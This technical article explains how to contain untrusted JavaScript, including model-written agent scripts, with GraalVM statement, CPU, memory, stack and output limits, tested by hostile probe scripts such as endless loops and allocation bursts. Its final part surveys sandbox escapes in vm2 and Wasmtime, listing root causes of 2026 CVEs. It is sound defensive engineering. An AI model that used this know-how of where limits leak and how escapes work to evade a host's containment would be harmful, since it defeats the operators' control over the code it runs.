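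An older release counts fewer executions for the same program. Oracle's *Profiling Command Line Tools*, which covers version 20, lists a total of 351,278,226, against 468,336,895 in the current guide. The difference of 117,058,669 is one execution for every test of the condition. At three executions per iteration, about 166,000 iterations would fit within the limit. GraalVM's *Class ResourceLimits* includes an example consistent with the older count, where a limit of 500 ends `while(true);` after 500 iterations. An upgrade can therefore cut the number of iterations a script may run by a quarter, even if the script and the limit stay the same.

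The whole tracing run recorded about 468 million statements, more than 900 times Playground's budget of 500,000. A separate run of the same program under GraalVM's sampling profiler took about 2.5 seconds. At that average speed, a script would use up the budget in less than three milliseconds. Short scripts run more slowly because the engine has not yet compiled them, but the budget is still small for scripts that process data row by row.

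Suppose a tool loops over the rows of a spreadsheet with four statements in the loop body, and the engine counts six statements per row. The tool gets its Local Pass on a sample of 1,000 rows, which takes 6,000 statements. A file of 100,000 rows takes 600,000, and the engine cancels the run. The tool's author cannot raise the limit in the tool's settings, because it is set in the application's configuration file and applies to every tool.

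### What the count misses

A slow built-in operation can fit inside one statement. According to GraalVM, `Array.sort` may count as one statement, whatever the size of the array. The counter can stop the code only when execution enters the next statement, so it cannot interrupt a sort that has already begun.

| Statement in the script | Work it can start | What has to contain it |
|---|---|---|
| `rows.sort()` | Sorting an array of any size | A limit on processor time |
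| `pattern.test(text)` | A search that, for some patterns, is slow even on short text | A limit on processor time |
| `fetch(url)` | A network request that may take 30 seconds | A limit on elapsed time, and a cap on calls |
| `safety.fs.find(...)` | A walk through a directory tree | Limits inside the helper function |
| `new Array(n).fill(0)` | Filling a large part of memory | A limit on heap memory |

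If a script passes its own comparison function to `sort`, the statements in that function count toward the limit each time `sort` calls it. The script can therefore reach the limit on an array that it could sort without a custom comparison function.

The statement limit doesn't count work done inside host functions, because they run Java code. A loop that only calls `fetch` executes about three statements per iteration, so a limit of 500,000 would allow more than 160,000 requests. Playground's 30-second timeout would normally end the script long before that, but the script could still send a great many requests to a fast server in that time. If the number of requests matters, the helper function should count its calls and reject any after, say, the fiftieth.

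Parsing does not count toward the statement limit either. A script that builds a huge string of code and passes it to `eval` can keep the parser busy before any of the new code runs.

An embedder can check a suspicious operation by running it under a tiny limit:

```java
ResourceLimits ten = ResourceLimits.newBuilder()
        .statementLimit(10, PUBLIC_SOURCES)
        .build();

try (Context context = Context.newBuilder("js")
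        .resourceLimits(ten).build()) {
    context.eval("js",
        "new Array(1_000_000).fill(0).map(Math.random).sort().length");
    System.out.println("Finished within ten statements");
}
```

If the script finishes, the statement limit does not count the million elements. The same test works for the regular expressions that an application's scripts rely on and for each helper function the host provides. Any operation that finishes on a large input without triggering the statement limit needs another limit.

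### Why count when there is a clock

According to GraalVM's documentation, a statement limit is unsuitable for limiting time, and an embedder must combine it with more reliable measures. GraalVM's two strictest sandbox policies, ISOLATED and UNTRUSTED, require a limit on processor time but not on statements. An embedder who can set only one of these limits should limit processor time.

The statement count is still useful because it depends much less on the machine than processor time does. A script that finishes in 400 milliseconds on a developer's laptop may take twice as long on a small cloud server, but its statement count is the same on both if the engine version and input are the same and the script does not depend on the time or on random numbers. A script that exceeds the limit in production will then also exceed it on the laptop, which makes the failure much easier to reproduce. An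 automated test can also require that a tool stay under a given count, and the test will not fail just because the build server is busy.

The statement limit also stops a tight loop early. In the prime-number example, an endless loop would reach the limit of 500,000 statements within milliseconds, whereas under Playground's time limit it could run for 30 seconds.

The number of statements reveals little about how long a script will run, though. GraalVM's sample trace of a Python program shows about 1.35 million statements per second of processor time, while the prime-number program managed roughly 187 million per second. This is not a fair comparison, because the languages, the programs and possibly the machines differ, but it shows how widely the rate can vary.

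### Choosing the number

The best way to choose a sensible limit is to measure what real scripts use. With the option `sandbox.TraceLimits` enabled, GraalVM records a workload's maximum use of each resource and reports it in its log file when the workload ends. GraalVM's documentation suggests tracing a server under a stress test or during its busiest hours.

The report ends with recommended limits, which an embedder should not copy blindly. In GraalVM's sample, from that Python program, the two sets of recommendations contradict each other:

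| Resource | Measured | Recommended for Java code | Recommended for the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 9,441,565 | 1,000 | 9,441,565 |
| Processor time | 7 s | 10 ms | 7 s |
| Heap memory | 12 MB | 2 MB | 12 MB |

With the values for Java code, the program would reach its limit of 1,000 statements in under a millisecond at its average speed, about one ten-thousandth of the way through its run. Those values seem to come from a trace of a much smaller program. The values for the command line match the measurements but leave no margin, so the engine would cancel a correct script if the input had one more row or a loop ran one more time.

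`sandbox.TraceLimits` needs an edition that supports the sandbox options. On any edition, an embedder can find the count for a repeatable script by searching for the smallest limit under which it still finishes:

```java
static long statementsUsed(String script, long high) {
    long low = 1;
    while (low < high) {
        long middle = (low + high) / 2;
        if (finishes(script, middle)) high = middle;
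        else low = middle + 1;
    }
    return low;
}
```

`finishes` stands for a method that runs the script in a new context with the given limit and returns whether it completed. `high` must be large enough for the script to succeed. If `high` starts at 500,000, the search needs at most 19 runs. Because the script runs many times and often stops before it finishes, its helper functions should be harmless substitutes that return fixed data.

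The measured runs should include the largest inputs that users are likely to supply, not just the sample that came with the tool. A limit of ten times the highest count is a reasonable starting point. The margin adds little running time because a runaway loop gets through the extra statements quickly. Raising Playground's limit tenfold, to five million, would let an endless loop run for about 27 milliseconds at the speed of the prime-number program, or just under four seconds at the speed of the Python one.

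Code is harder to measure in advance when a model writes a new script for every task. A host can start with a generous limit, record which scripts hit it, and check whether they were stuck or doing useful work. If most were doing useful work, the limit is too low. GraalVM advises measuring again after a change in workload or major version, and the doubled loop condition is a good reason to do so.

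### Excluding trusted set-up code

Many hosts run a script of their own before the model's, for example to define convenient functions. Its statements come out of the same budget unless the host resets the count:

```java
context.eval(setupScript);      // the host's own code
context.resetLimits();
context.eval("js", modelScript);
```

`resetLimits` also restores the allowances for processor time and output, but not for heap memory. Objects that the set-up script leaves in memory still count towards the heap limit.

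The reset clears only the count of statements that have already run. If the model's script later calls a function from the set-up script, the statements inside that function count toward the limit. An embedder could exempt the set-up script with the `statementLimit` filter, but then the limit would not apply to a set-up function that loops over whatever the model's script passes in.

A host that reuses a context for several scripts can call `resetLimits` before each one, so that the statement limit applies to each script separately instead of to all of them together. The host should never call `resetLimits` from a function that guest code can reach, because a script could then run forever by triggering a reset every few thousand statements.

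### After the limit

Once a context hits its statement limit, any further use of it throws a `PolyglotException`, and calling `resetLimits` does not make it usable again. No more guest code can run, so the script cannot use a `catch` or `finally` block to continue or clean up. Anything the script has already done through host functions is not undone, such as partly writing a file or sending a message. The host should discard the context and create a new one for the next script.

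The exception has two methods that help the host recognise what happened. `isCancelled()` returns true when the context was cancelled, and `isResourceExhausted()` when a resource ran out. GraalVM documents both as true for `sandbox.MaxStatements`, but for `statementLimit` it mentions only `isCancelled()`. Both are also true after the limits on processor time, heap memory and output, so they cannot identify the statement limit on their own. The wording of the message can, but it differs between the option and the 21.0 version of `statementLimit`. The `onLimit` listener is more dependable, because `ResourceLimits` supports no other kind of limit:

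```java
AtomicBoolean outOfStatements = new AtomicBoolean();

ResourceLimits limits = ResourceLimits.newBuilder()
        .statementLimit(500_000, PUBLIC_SOURCES)
        .onLimit(event -> outOfStatements.set(true))
        .build();

try (Context context = Context.newBuilder("js")
        .resourceLimits(limits).build()) {
    return context.eval("js", script).toString();
} catch (PolyglotException e) {
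    if (outOfStatements.get())
        return "Stopped: the script exceeded 500,000 statements.";
    if (e.isCancelled() || e.isResourceExhausted())
        return "Stopped: the script exceeded another limit.";
    return "The script failed: " + e.getMessage();
}
```

The listener should only set the flag. In version 21.0, if the listener throws an exception, the host receives that exception instead of the cancellation.

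The model will use the text it gets back to write its next attempt. If that text is only "Execution failed", the model may submit the same script again. A more useful message names the limit, states that there is no result, and lists what the host functions had already done, so that the model doesn't, for example, send the same email twice. It can also give the line where the script stopped. The 21.0 code attaches the current statement to the exception, and the host can read its position with `getSourceLocation()`. For a runaway loop, that line is usually inside the loop or in a function that the loop calls.

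A message for the spreadsheet tool might read: "Stopped at line 14 after 500,000 statements, with no result. No files were changed. Check that the loop ends, or process fewer rows per call." The message suggests processing fewer rows because the script may have been correct but needed more statements than the limit allows.

Each new attempt starts in a new context with a full budget of 500,000 statements. A model that keeps rewriting the same endless loop can therefore run any number of statements in total, unless the host also limits the number of attempts per task.

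## Limiting time, memory, stack and output

GraalVM has other `sandbox.` options that limit processor time, memory, stack depth and output, to contain work that a statement limit misses. They need the same editions as `sandbox.MaxStatements`. None of them limits elapsed time, so the host has to supply its own timer.

### Processor time

`sandbox.MaxCPUTime` limits how long processors can spend running a context's code. According to GraalVM, this includes time in host methods that the script calls, but usually not time waiting for a lock, input or output. A script that computes for 0.3 seconds and waits 20 seconds for a web page therefore uses about 0.3 seconds of the limit. GraalVM adds up the time of all threads in a context, so two busy threads would reach a two-second limit in one second.

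A separate high-priority thread compares the total processor time used with the limit every 10 milliseconds by default. With a limit of 500 milliseconds, an endless loop should end after 500 to 510 milliseconds of processor time, plus the time it takes to stop. GraalVM does not guarantee this accuracy, because events such as a full garbage collection can delay the check for much longer.

Unlike statement counting, the time limit doesn't slow down a script that stays within it. Cancelling a context can temporarily slow other contexts on the same engine.

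According to GraalVM's sandboxing guide, the duration must be positive, but in a recent release zero means "no limit", so the host should reject zero here too.

### How a running script stops

GraalVM stops a script by making the script's own thread throw an exception. According to GraalVM's *Truffle Language Safepoint Tutorial*, the engine adds a quick check, called a safepoint poll, at the end of each loop iteration and when a function returns. To cancel a context, GraalVM queues an action for each of the context's threads, and each thread runs the action at its next poll and abandons the script.

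The wait for the next poll is usually very short. In the tutorial's sample measurement of a JavaScript benchmark, the main thread polled 83 million times, on average every 0.45 microseconds. The longest gap was 105 milliseconds. According to GraalVM, the longest gap should be close to the longest garbage-collection pause.

Built-in operations are less predictable, because a long sort or text search stops promptly only if the engine's developers put polls inside it. According to GraalVM, guest operations poll regularly, but developers can leave out a poll by mistake. The release after GraalVM for JDK 24.0.1 added one that was missing from a bytecode interpreter's loop. Third-party native code cannot poll, so cancellation must wait until it returns. An embedder can look for such gaps with the experimental option `engine.TraceMissingSafepointPollInterval`, which prints a stack trace whenever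 a thread goes longer than a chosen number of milliseconds without polling.

Host methods don't poll automatically either. If an exported method loops over a large collection, cancelling the context won't end that loop unless the method checks for itself:

```java
for (Row row : rows) {
    process(row);
    Context.getCurrent().safepoint();   // throws if the context is cancelled
}
```

### Interrupting a thread does not stop a guest loop

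Java has a general way to ask a thread to stop, `Thread.interrupt()`, which sets a flag on the thread. Methods that wait, such as `Thread.sleep`, respond to the flag by throwing an `InterruptedException`. `Future.cancel(true)` does the same for a task in a thread pool, where a `Future` is the host's handle on the task. Two methods of GraalVM's `Context` have similar names but work differently:

| Host call | Effect on `while (true);` | Guest `finally` blocks | Context afterwards |
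|---|---|---|---|
| `Thread.interrupt()` or `Future.cancel(true)` | No documented effect | Do not run, because the loop continues | Still busy |
| `Context.interrupt(timeout)` | Throws an exception at the next poll | Run | Usable |
| `Context.close(true)` | Cancels the script at the next poll | Do not run | Closed |

A guest loop polls for actions that GraalVM has queued, and setting Java's interrupt flag does not queue one. GraalVM's *Class TruffleSafepoint* describes `Thread.interrupt()` only as a way to wake a thread blocked in a call that supports interruption. In GraalVM's example of stopping a harmful script, the host submits an endless loop to a thread pool and holds the task's `Future`, but stops the loop with `context.close(true)`.

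The problem of stopping a running script is older than GraalJS. According to an OpenJDK bug report about Java's general scripting interface, calling `cancel()` on a `Future` does not guarantee termination. In 2018 a Nashorn user wrote to an OpenJDK mailing list that endless loops ignored `Thread.interrupt()`. Humer (2018), in *Thread.strop removed*, replied for GraalVM that its JavaScript engine could time out any script, including an endless loop with an empty body. At that time, GraalVM did this by discarding the loop's compiled code and throwing an exception at the next statement. Version 21.1 replaced this mechanism with safepoint polls.

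Spring AI Playground nevertheless relies on `Future.cancel(true)` for its 30-second timeout. According to GraalVM's documentation, this does not stop an endless loop unless the application also calls one of the two `Context` methods. Without that call, the caller would receive a timeout error after 30 seconds while the script kept running. Spring AI Playground's documentation contradicts this, claiming that the loop ends "because the thread interrupt propagates through GraalVM's context".

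This mistake goes unnoticed with a plain endless loop, because the statement limit ends the loop within milliseconds. It matters for work that the statement count misses, such as sorting an enormous array, because Playground documents nothing else that would stop it. `Future.cancel(true)` does help with a slow web server, because Playground's `fetch` uses Java's `HttpClient`, whose blocking `send` method responds to interrupts.

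Playground runs each script on a virtual thread, a lightweight Java thread that uses an ordinary platform thread while it runs. A script that waits releases its platform thread, but one that is computing keeps it. The documentation's claim that hung tools cannot tie up platform threads is therefore true only of scripts that wait. By default, Java provides about one platform thread per processor core to run virtual threads, so eight scripts stuck in sorts on an eight-core machine could stall all the application's other virtual threads.

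### A timer that works

To limit elapsed time, the host can try `Context.interrupt` first and then call `Context.close(true)`:

```java
static final ScheduledExecutorService ALARMS =
        Executors.newScheduledThreadPool(4);

static String evalWithin(Context context, String script, Duration limit) {
    AtomicBoolean late = new AtomicBoolean();
    ScheduledFuture<?> alarm = ALARMS.schedule(() -> {
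        late.set(true);
        try {
            context.interrupt(Duration.ofSeconds(1));
        } catch (TimeoutException stillRunning) {
            // close(true) follows in any case
        }
        context.close(true);
    }, limit.toMillis(), TimeUnit.MILLISECONDS);

    try {
        return context.eval("js", script).toString();
    } catch (PolyglotException e) {
        if (late.get())
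            return "Stopped after " + limit.toMillis() + " ms.";
        throw e;
    } finally {
        alarm.cancel(false);
    }
}
```

A GraalVM discussion on GitHub, *Does GraalVM polyglot api support "interuptions"*, recommends the same order, because a script can keep running after an interrupt, for example by entering another endless loop in a `finally` block, but not after `close(true)`. The interrupt is still worth trying first because it gives well-behaved code a second to clean up.

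The alarm has to run on a different thread from the script. GraalVM's *Class Context* specifies that `interrupt` fails if the calling thread is inside the context, and that a duration of zero means waiting indefinitely. The code uses a pool of four alarm threads because each alarm can occupy its thread for a second or more, so a single thread would delay other alarms.

Neither call can end a host method that ignores interruption, so a helper function that contacts a server needs its own timeout, preferably shorter than the script's. Spring AI Playground allows five seconds to connect and 30 seconds for the whole request. The script's own limit is also 30 seconds, so if a request hangs, the script has no time left to handle the error and try another server.

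### Memory that a script keeps

`sandbox.MaxHeapMemory` limits a context's retained size, which is the memory occupied by objects that the script can still reach. A script can create a gigabyte of text and stay within a small limit if it soon discards the text. Memory that host methods allocate does not count, so in Playground the limit would exclude the host's own buffer for a 10 MB web page.

Measuring retained size means examining the context's objects, which is slow, so GraalVM first uses an estimate:

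```text
estimate = retained size at the last measurement
         + bytes allocated since that measurement began

if estimate > check factor × limit:  measure the retained size
if retained size > limit:            cancel the context
```

The check factor is 1.0 by default. GraalVM's documentation works through a limit of 100 MB with a factor of 0.5, which means that GraalVM measures whenever the estimate reaches 50 MB. The table's first row is GraalVM's example, and the others continue it with invented measurements:

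| Allocated since the last measurement | Estimate | Measured retained size | Allocation before the next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MB | 0 + 50 = 50 MB | 25 MB | 25 MB |
| 25 MB | 25 + 25 = 50 MB | 40 MB | 10 MB |
| 10 MB | 40 + 10 = 50 MB | 60 MB | None |

In the last row, the script is still 40 MB below its limit, so GraalVM does not cancel it. But the estimate can no longer fall below 50 MB unless the script releases objects, so GraalVM keeps measuring. By default, it starts measurements at least 10 milliseconds apart. With a low factor, GraalVM detects excessive memory use sooner but spends more time measuring harmless scripts that need over half their limit.

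### How a burst of allocation gets past the limit

According to GraalVM, this memory limit is "soft" and does not prevent out-of-memory errors. By default, GraalVM checks the number of allocated bytes every 10 milliseconds. A script that allocates 2 GB per second can add 20 MB between checks, and more while GraalVM is measuring. A single statement that creates a huge array can request hundreds of megabytes before any check runs.

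A script that exhausts a shared heap can cause an `OutOfMemoryError` in whichever thread next tries to allocate memory. If that is the script's thread, the host receives a `PolyglotException` whose `isResourceExhausted()` method returns true, according to GraalVM's *Class PolyglotException*. If the thread is serving another user, that user's request fails instead.

GraalVM's second trigger, for shared heaps, fires when the whole JVM heap is 70% full. GraalVM then pauses every context that has a memory limit, measures each one and cancels those above their limits. A script that uses a lot of memory can therefore hold up every other script that has a limit. Contexts without a limit keep running, so the trigger works best if the host sets a limit on every context. By default, the trigger doesn't work if another library, such as a monitoring tool, has already set a usage threshold on the JVM's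 memory.

Playground's settings include no memory limit, and its tool specification requires only a timeout and a statement limit. These offer little protection against a loop such as this:

```javascript
const kept = [];
while (true) kept.push(new Array(10_000_000).fill(0));
```

Each pass keeps 40 MB in memory, at four bytes per number. A hundred passes would need 4 GB but would run only a few hundred of the 500,000 statements allowed.

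### A hard cap on the heap

GraalVM's `engine.MaxIsolateMemory` sets a hard cap on heap size, but it requires guest code to run in an isolate with its own heap. An allocation that would exceed the cap then fails in the guest's heap without affecting the host's, however quickly the script allocates memory.

The hard cap has to be larger than the soft limit because the guest heap also holds uncollected garbage and the engine's data. GraalVM's sample configuration for its strictest policy, UNTRUSTED, uses a soft limit of 128 MB and a hard cap of 1,024 MB.

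The soft memory limit and the hard cap are both useful when contexts share an engine, because those contexts also share one isolate heap. With only the hard cap, one script could use all the memory and make the others fail. The soft limit applies to each context separately, and the host can identify from its error message which limit the script exceeded.

### Stack frames, syntax-tree depth and threads

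Each function call adds a frame to the thread's stack to hold the call's local data until the function returns. `sandbox.MaxStackFrames` limits the number of frames. GraalVM increments a per-thread counter when a function starts and decrements it when the function returns, so this limit does not depend on a periodic check.

Without a frame limit, endless recursion fills the stack. JavaScript engines usually then throw a `RangeError`, which the script can catch before trying again. The frame limit cancels the context instead.

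Frames vary in size, so a frame limit alone does not cap how much stack a script can use. `sandbox.MaxASTDepth` limits how deeply expressions can nest within one function. Deeper nesting uses more stack because the engine goes through more levels of its syntax tree. The limit counts only nodes that tools can instrument, so it is an indirect measure of frame size.

A script can also call a host method when the stack is almost full, making the stack overflow in the host's code. GraalVM's ISOLATED policy requires a setting called host call stack headroom, which blocks such a call if too little stack space remains.

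`sandbox.MaxThreads` limits how many threads can use a context at once. It has little effect in GraalJS, which allows only one thread at a time, but setting it documents the embedder's intention and would matter for other guest languages.

### Output

`sandbox.MaxOutputStreamSize` and `sandbox.MaxErrorStreamSize` limit the bytes a script can write to standard output and standard error. GraalVM's example sets the first to 100 KB (102,400 bytes) and runs a loop that prints "Log message". The resulting error reports 102,408 bytes. Each message takes 12 bytes including its line break, so the loop stopped at message 8,534, the first to exceed the limit.

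The overshoot was only eight bytes because the messages were short. A script could build a string of many megabytes and print it in one call. GraalVM's documentation does not specify how much of a message that exceeds the limit reaches the host's stream, so a stream that stores output in memory should enforce its own maximum size. The stored text is in the host's heap, where the guest's memory limits don't apply.

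Other kinds of script output need separate limits. Playground's `console.log` keeps at most 1,000 entries per run, but the documentation gives no maximum length for an entry. A script's return value can also be huge, and in an agent it may go straight into the model's context, so the host should check its length first.

### Which limit catches which fault

In the table, "Late" means the limit stops the fault only after a lot of output. "Partly" means the limit works only for some scripts or only together with another limit.

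| Limit | Endless loop | Costly built-in | Allocation burst | Deep recursion | Flooded log | Slow service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | Yes | No | Partly | No | Late | No |
| Processor time | Yes | Yes | No | No | Late | No |
| Elapsed time | Yes | Yes | No | No | Late | Yes |
| Soft memory limit | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Hard heap cap | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
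| Stack frames | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Syntax-tree depth | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Threads | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Output size | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The two time limits stop a long-running built-in function only if it regularly checks whether it should stop, and the elapsed-time limit stops a waiting host method only if that method responds to interruption. The statement limit can stop code that rapidly allocates many small objects, but not code that allocates a few large arrays. Endless recursion usually exhausts the stack before it reaches the statement limit or either time limit.

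Playground limits the number of statements, the elapsed time and the number of log entries. If its timeout does no more than documented, Playground can reliably stop endless loops and calls to slow services. The serious gaps are resource-heavy built-in calls and bursts of memory allocation, since either can affect the whole application. The project lists the statement limit and the timeout as protection against unbounded recursion, but the stack will probably overflow before either takes effect.

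### A starting configuration

These settings suit short scripts that process modest amounts of data. They use the ISOLATED policy because the hard heap cap needs it:

```java
static Context newGuestContext(OutputStream out, OutputStream err) {
    return Context.newBuilder("js")
            .sandbox(SandboxPolicy.ISOLATED)
            .out(out)
            .err(err)
            .option("engine.MaxIsolateMemory", "256MB")
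            .option("sandbox.MaxHeapMemory", "64MB")
            .option("sandbox.MaxCPUTime", "2s")
            .option("sandbox.MaxStatements", "5000000")
            .option("sandbox.MaxStackFrames", "500")
            .option("sandbox.MaxASTDepth", "64")
            .option("sandbox.MaxThreads", "1")
            .option("sandbox.MaxOutputStreamSize", "64KB")
            .option("sandbox.MaxErrorStreamSize", "64KB")
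            .build();
}
```

| Limit | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hard heap cap | 256 MB | The value in GraalVM's ISOLATED example. Eight such contexts with separate engines could use 2 GB |
| Soft memory limit | 64 MB | Leaves 192 MB for the engine and for overshoot, or about 0.2 seconds of allocation at 1 GB per second |
| Processor time | 2 s | The value in GraalVM's examples, and long enough for most small jobs |
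| Elapsed time | 10 s, through `evalWithin` | Leaves time for a web request or two. Helper functions should time out after about 4 s |
| Statements | 5,000,000 | Ends a tight loop well before the limit on processor time |
| Stack frames | 500 | Leaves about 2 KB per call on a 1 MB stack |
| Syntax-tree depth | 64 | GraalVM's tracing report recommends it for a program that measured 15 |
| Threads | 1 | GraalJS needs no more |
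| Output and errors | 64 KB each | Over a thousand lines of ordinary log text |

Traces of real scripts will give better values than these. The settings in GraalVM's UNTRUSTED sample are worse because they fit a script that prints one greeting. The sample limits output to 32 bytes, and "Hello JavaScript!" with a line break takes 18, so printing it twice would exceed the limit.

A Community Edition host that runs GraalJS in its own heap can limit a script only with `statementLimit`, a timer and output streams that enforce a maximum size. None of these prevents a script from suddenly allocating a large amount of memory.

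### Testing each limit

A test should check which limit ended each script. Otherwise, a statement limit that stops everything could hide a missing limit on processor time.

```java
record Probe(String message, String script) {}

List<Probe> probes = List.of(
    new Probe("Maximum statements", "while (true);"),
    new Probe("Maximum CPU time", """
        const numbers = new Array(100_000).fill(0).map(Math.random);
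        while (true) numbers.slice().sort();"""),
    new Probe("Maximum heap memory", """
        const kept = [];
        while (true) kept.push(new Array(1_000).fill(0));"""),
    new Probe("", """
        function down() { return down() + 1; }
        try { down(); } catch (e) { }"""),
    new Probe("", """
        const same = x => x;
        try { eval('same('.repeat(200) + '1' + ')'.repeat(200)); }
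        catch (e) { }"""),
    new Probe("Maximum output stream", "while (true) console.log('line');"),
    new Probe("Maximum error stream", "while (true) console.error('line');"));

for (Probe probe : probes) {
    try (Context context = newGuestContext(
            OutputStream.nullOutputStream(),
            OutputStream.nullOutputStream())) {
        context.eval("js", probe.script());
        throw new AssertionError("Nothing stopped: " + probe.script());
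    } catch (PolyglotException e) {
        if (!e.isCancelled() || !e.getMessage().startsWith(probe.message()))
            throw new AssertionError(probe.script(), e);
    }
}
```

The processor-time probe sorts repeatedly, so it uses its two seconds on few statements. The memory probe allocates in small steps so the soft limit has time to take effect. If the memory probe fails with a different message, the guest heap may have filled up before GraalVM finished measuring, and the gap between the two memory limits is probably too small.

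GraalVM's guide does not give the messages for the stack-frame and syntax-tree depth limits, so those two probes catch every ordinary error instead. If the limit is missing, the script catches the stack overflow or evaluates the nested expression and then finishes normally, which the test reports as a failure.

The hard cap needs a separate test run with the soft limit raised above 256 MB. A single statement that fills an array with 100 million numbers should then fail while the host keeps answering other requests. `MaxThreads` has no probe because JavaScript cannot start a second thread in this context.

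For elapsed time, the script has to wait without using the processor. A small host class can imitate a slow service:

```java
public class SlowService {
    @HostAccess.Export
    public void answer() throws InterruptedException {
        Thread.sleep(60_000);
    }
}
```

The test passes an instance to the script as `slow` and calls `evalWithin(context, "slow.answer()", Duration.ofMillis(200))`. The call should return the "Stopped" message within about two seconds. A second run should replace the wait with the sorting loop from the processor-time probe, because a timer that only interrupts the Java thread could stop the wait but not the sort.

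## Where a sandbox in the same process fails against an attacker

An attacker who chooses the guest code can look for a way around the class filters, host access policies and resource limits that restrict what the code can do through the engine. When guest and host share a process, there are four main ways to attack: an unguarded path to a host object, a bug in the engine or its compiler, a timing leak, and exhaustion of shared memory. The embedder can block an unguarded path but can't fix a compiler bug by changing settings in the host's code. A timing leak can expose data even when every check works, and a script that fills the heap can stop the host without escaping the sandbox.

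### Unguarded paths to host objects

vm2 is a library for running untrusted scripts in Node.js, a runtime that executes JavaScript outside the browser. Host and guest code are both JavaScript there, and both run on one engine, V8. vm2 gives the script its own global variables and puts a JavaScript proxy around each host object the script can reach. The proxy is a wrapper that intercepts every read, write and call.

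This protects the host only if the proxies cover every path to it, and JavaScript has many. According to vm2's documentation, a script can follow an object's prototype chain, reach constructors through errors, and exploit the gaps between steps of asynchronous code. If any of these paths leads to an unwrapped host object, the script may be able to start programs on the server.

SCI, an interpreter for the Clojure language that can run on JavaScript or the Java virtual machine (JVM), has the same problem. It limits scripts to a set of approved functions, but a few of those can read any property of a JavaScript value, which is enough to reach functions that nobody approved. In *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe*, Borkent therefore warns against relying on the sandbox in Node.js. The warning does not cover the JVM, where most users of the SCI sandbox run it.

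### The vm2 record, 2023 to 2026

vm2's maintainer ended the project on 11 July 2023. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* reported that two critical flaws would stay unpatched and that demonstration code would follow in September. The closing notice, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, told developers not to use the library in production.

The project returned in October 2025 with version 3.10.0. In May 2026, The Hacker News (2026) listed twelve new flaws, with severity scores from 9.1 to 10 out of 10. The table adds four from other months. Each CVE number identifies one flaw in a public catalogue.

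| Date in 2026 | Flaw | Severity | Fixed in | Root cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | CVE-2026-22709 | 9.8 | 3.10.2 | vm2 cleaned the callbacks of one kind of promise but not of another |
| 4 May | CVE-2026-24120 | 9.8 | 3.10.5 | The repair of a 2023 flaw was incomplete |
| 4 May | CVE-2026-26956 | 9.8 | 3.10.5 | On Node.js 25, WebAssembly opened a path around the proxies |
| 4 May | CVE-2026-24781 | 9.8 | 3.11.0 | A function that displays objects opened a path around the proxies |
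| 4 May | CVE-2026-26332 | 9.8 | 3.11.0 | vm2 mishandled an error type that contains other errors |
| May | CVE-2026-24118 | 9.8 | 3.11.0 | vm2 did not fully guard a built-in function that inspects properties |
| May | CVE-2026-43997 | 10.0 | 3.11.0 | A script could obtain one of the host's basic constructors |
| May | CVE-2026-43999 | 9.9 | 3.11.0 | A permitted module could load forbidden ones |
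| 13 May | CVE-2026-44005 | 10.0 | 3.11.0 | A script could alter built-in objects that the host uses |
| May | CVE-2026-44006 | 10.0 | 3.11.0 | The proxies mishandled requests for an object's parent |
| May | CVE-2026-44007 | 9.1 | 3.11.1 | Access control was faulty |
| May | CVE-2026-44008 | 9.8 | 3.11.2 | One of vm2's own protective functions could run guest code |
| May | CVE-2026-44009 | 9.8 | 3.11.2 | vm2 mishandled exceptions that lack a parent object |
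| 12 June | CVE-2026-47140 | 10.0 | 3.11.4 | A deny list omitted two modules |
| 12 June | CVE-2026-47210 | 9.8 | 3.11.4 | A newer WebAssembly feature bypassed the promise checks |
| 27 September | CVE-2026-100721 | Critical | 3.12.2 | The check on external modules let unauthorised ones through |

OffSeq (2026), a threat-intelligence service, records the September flaw. Most of these flaws let a script run commands on the host. According to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, CVE-2026-44005 also let a script change the objects from which the host's own objects inherit, so host code could behave differently after the script had finished.

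A score of 9.8 assumes that anyone on the network can submit a script without logging in, so a team that runs only its own scripts faces less risk. OSV's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) rates the WebAssembly flaw critical, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-26956 vm2* (2026) rates it high.

### Repairs that did not last

vm2 repeatedly had flaws involving promises. One was still open when the project ended, and version 3.10.0 patched it, according to Averlon's *CVE-2023-37466*. In January, OSV's *CVE-2026-22709* (2026) described a different gap. vm2 sanitized callbacks on its own promises but not on the engine's promises, which async functions return. In May, OSV's *CVE-2026-24120* (2026) reported that the patch for the 2023 flaw was insufficient. In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-47210* (2026) described a bypass that used a WebAssembly feature available in some newer runtimes.

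GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* describes two more promise escapes, both in version 3.11.5 on Node.js 26. One arose because an optimisation in V8 skipped the promise functions that vm2 had replaced. Upgrading Node.js could therefore open an escape in an application even if its copy of vm2 had not changed.

vm2 also cleaned the errors contained in two compound types but not the field where an ordinary error records its cause, although the project's own list of defences had listed that field as already cleaned. Averlon's *CVE-2026-47686* gives this flaw a score of 10 and names version 3.11.6 as the fix. According to GitLab's advisories, 3.11.6 then mishandled a compound error that appeared twice in one pass.

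Deny lists also failed. OSV's *CVE-2026-47140* (2026) describes a list that blocked several dangerous Node.js modules but missed two that let a script run host code. According to GitLab, the list also omitted `child_process`, the module for starting other programs, until version 3.12.1.

The number of advisories partly reflects how hard people looked. Six researchers reported the twelve flaws of May, and one of them found five. The failed repairs are stronger evidence, because in each case someone was trying to remove a known danger and still missed a way to exploit it. Semgrep's *New Sandbox Escape Affecting Popular nodejs Sandbox library vm2* compares the repair work to whack-a-mole and recommends isolating user code instead of trying to sanitise it. vm2's maintainers largely agree. They expect more bypasses and strongly recommend stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources.

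### Bugs in the engine or its compiler

A bug in the engine's compiler may cause a script's machine code to read or write memory outside the guest's data. The class filter and the host access policy cannot prevent this, because the script reaches that memory without looking up a class or a member.

Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly, had two such bugs in October 2026. Its compiler, Cranelift, has to produce machine code that keeps each module's memory separate. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports that hostile modules could escape the sandbox, in one case only on ARM64 processors. *Wasmtime Patches Two Critical Sandbox Escapes* (Delgado, 2026) gives both flaws a score of 9.9 and lists the fixed versions as 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4 and 50.0.0. The embedder's only remedies for such a bug are to update the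 runtime and to have another boundary outside it.

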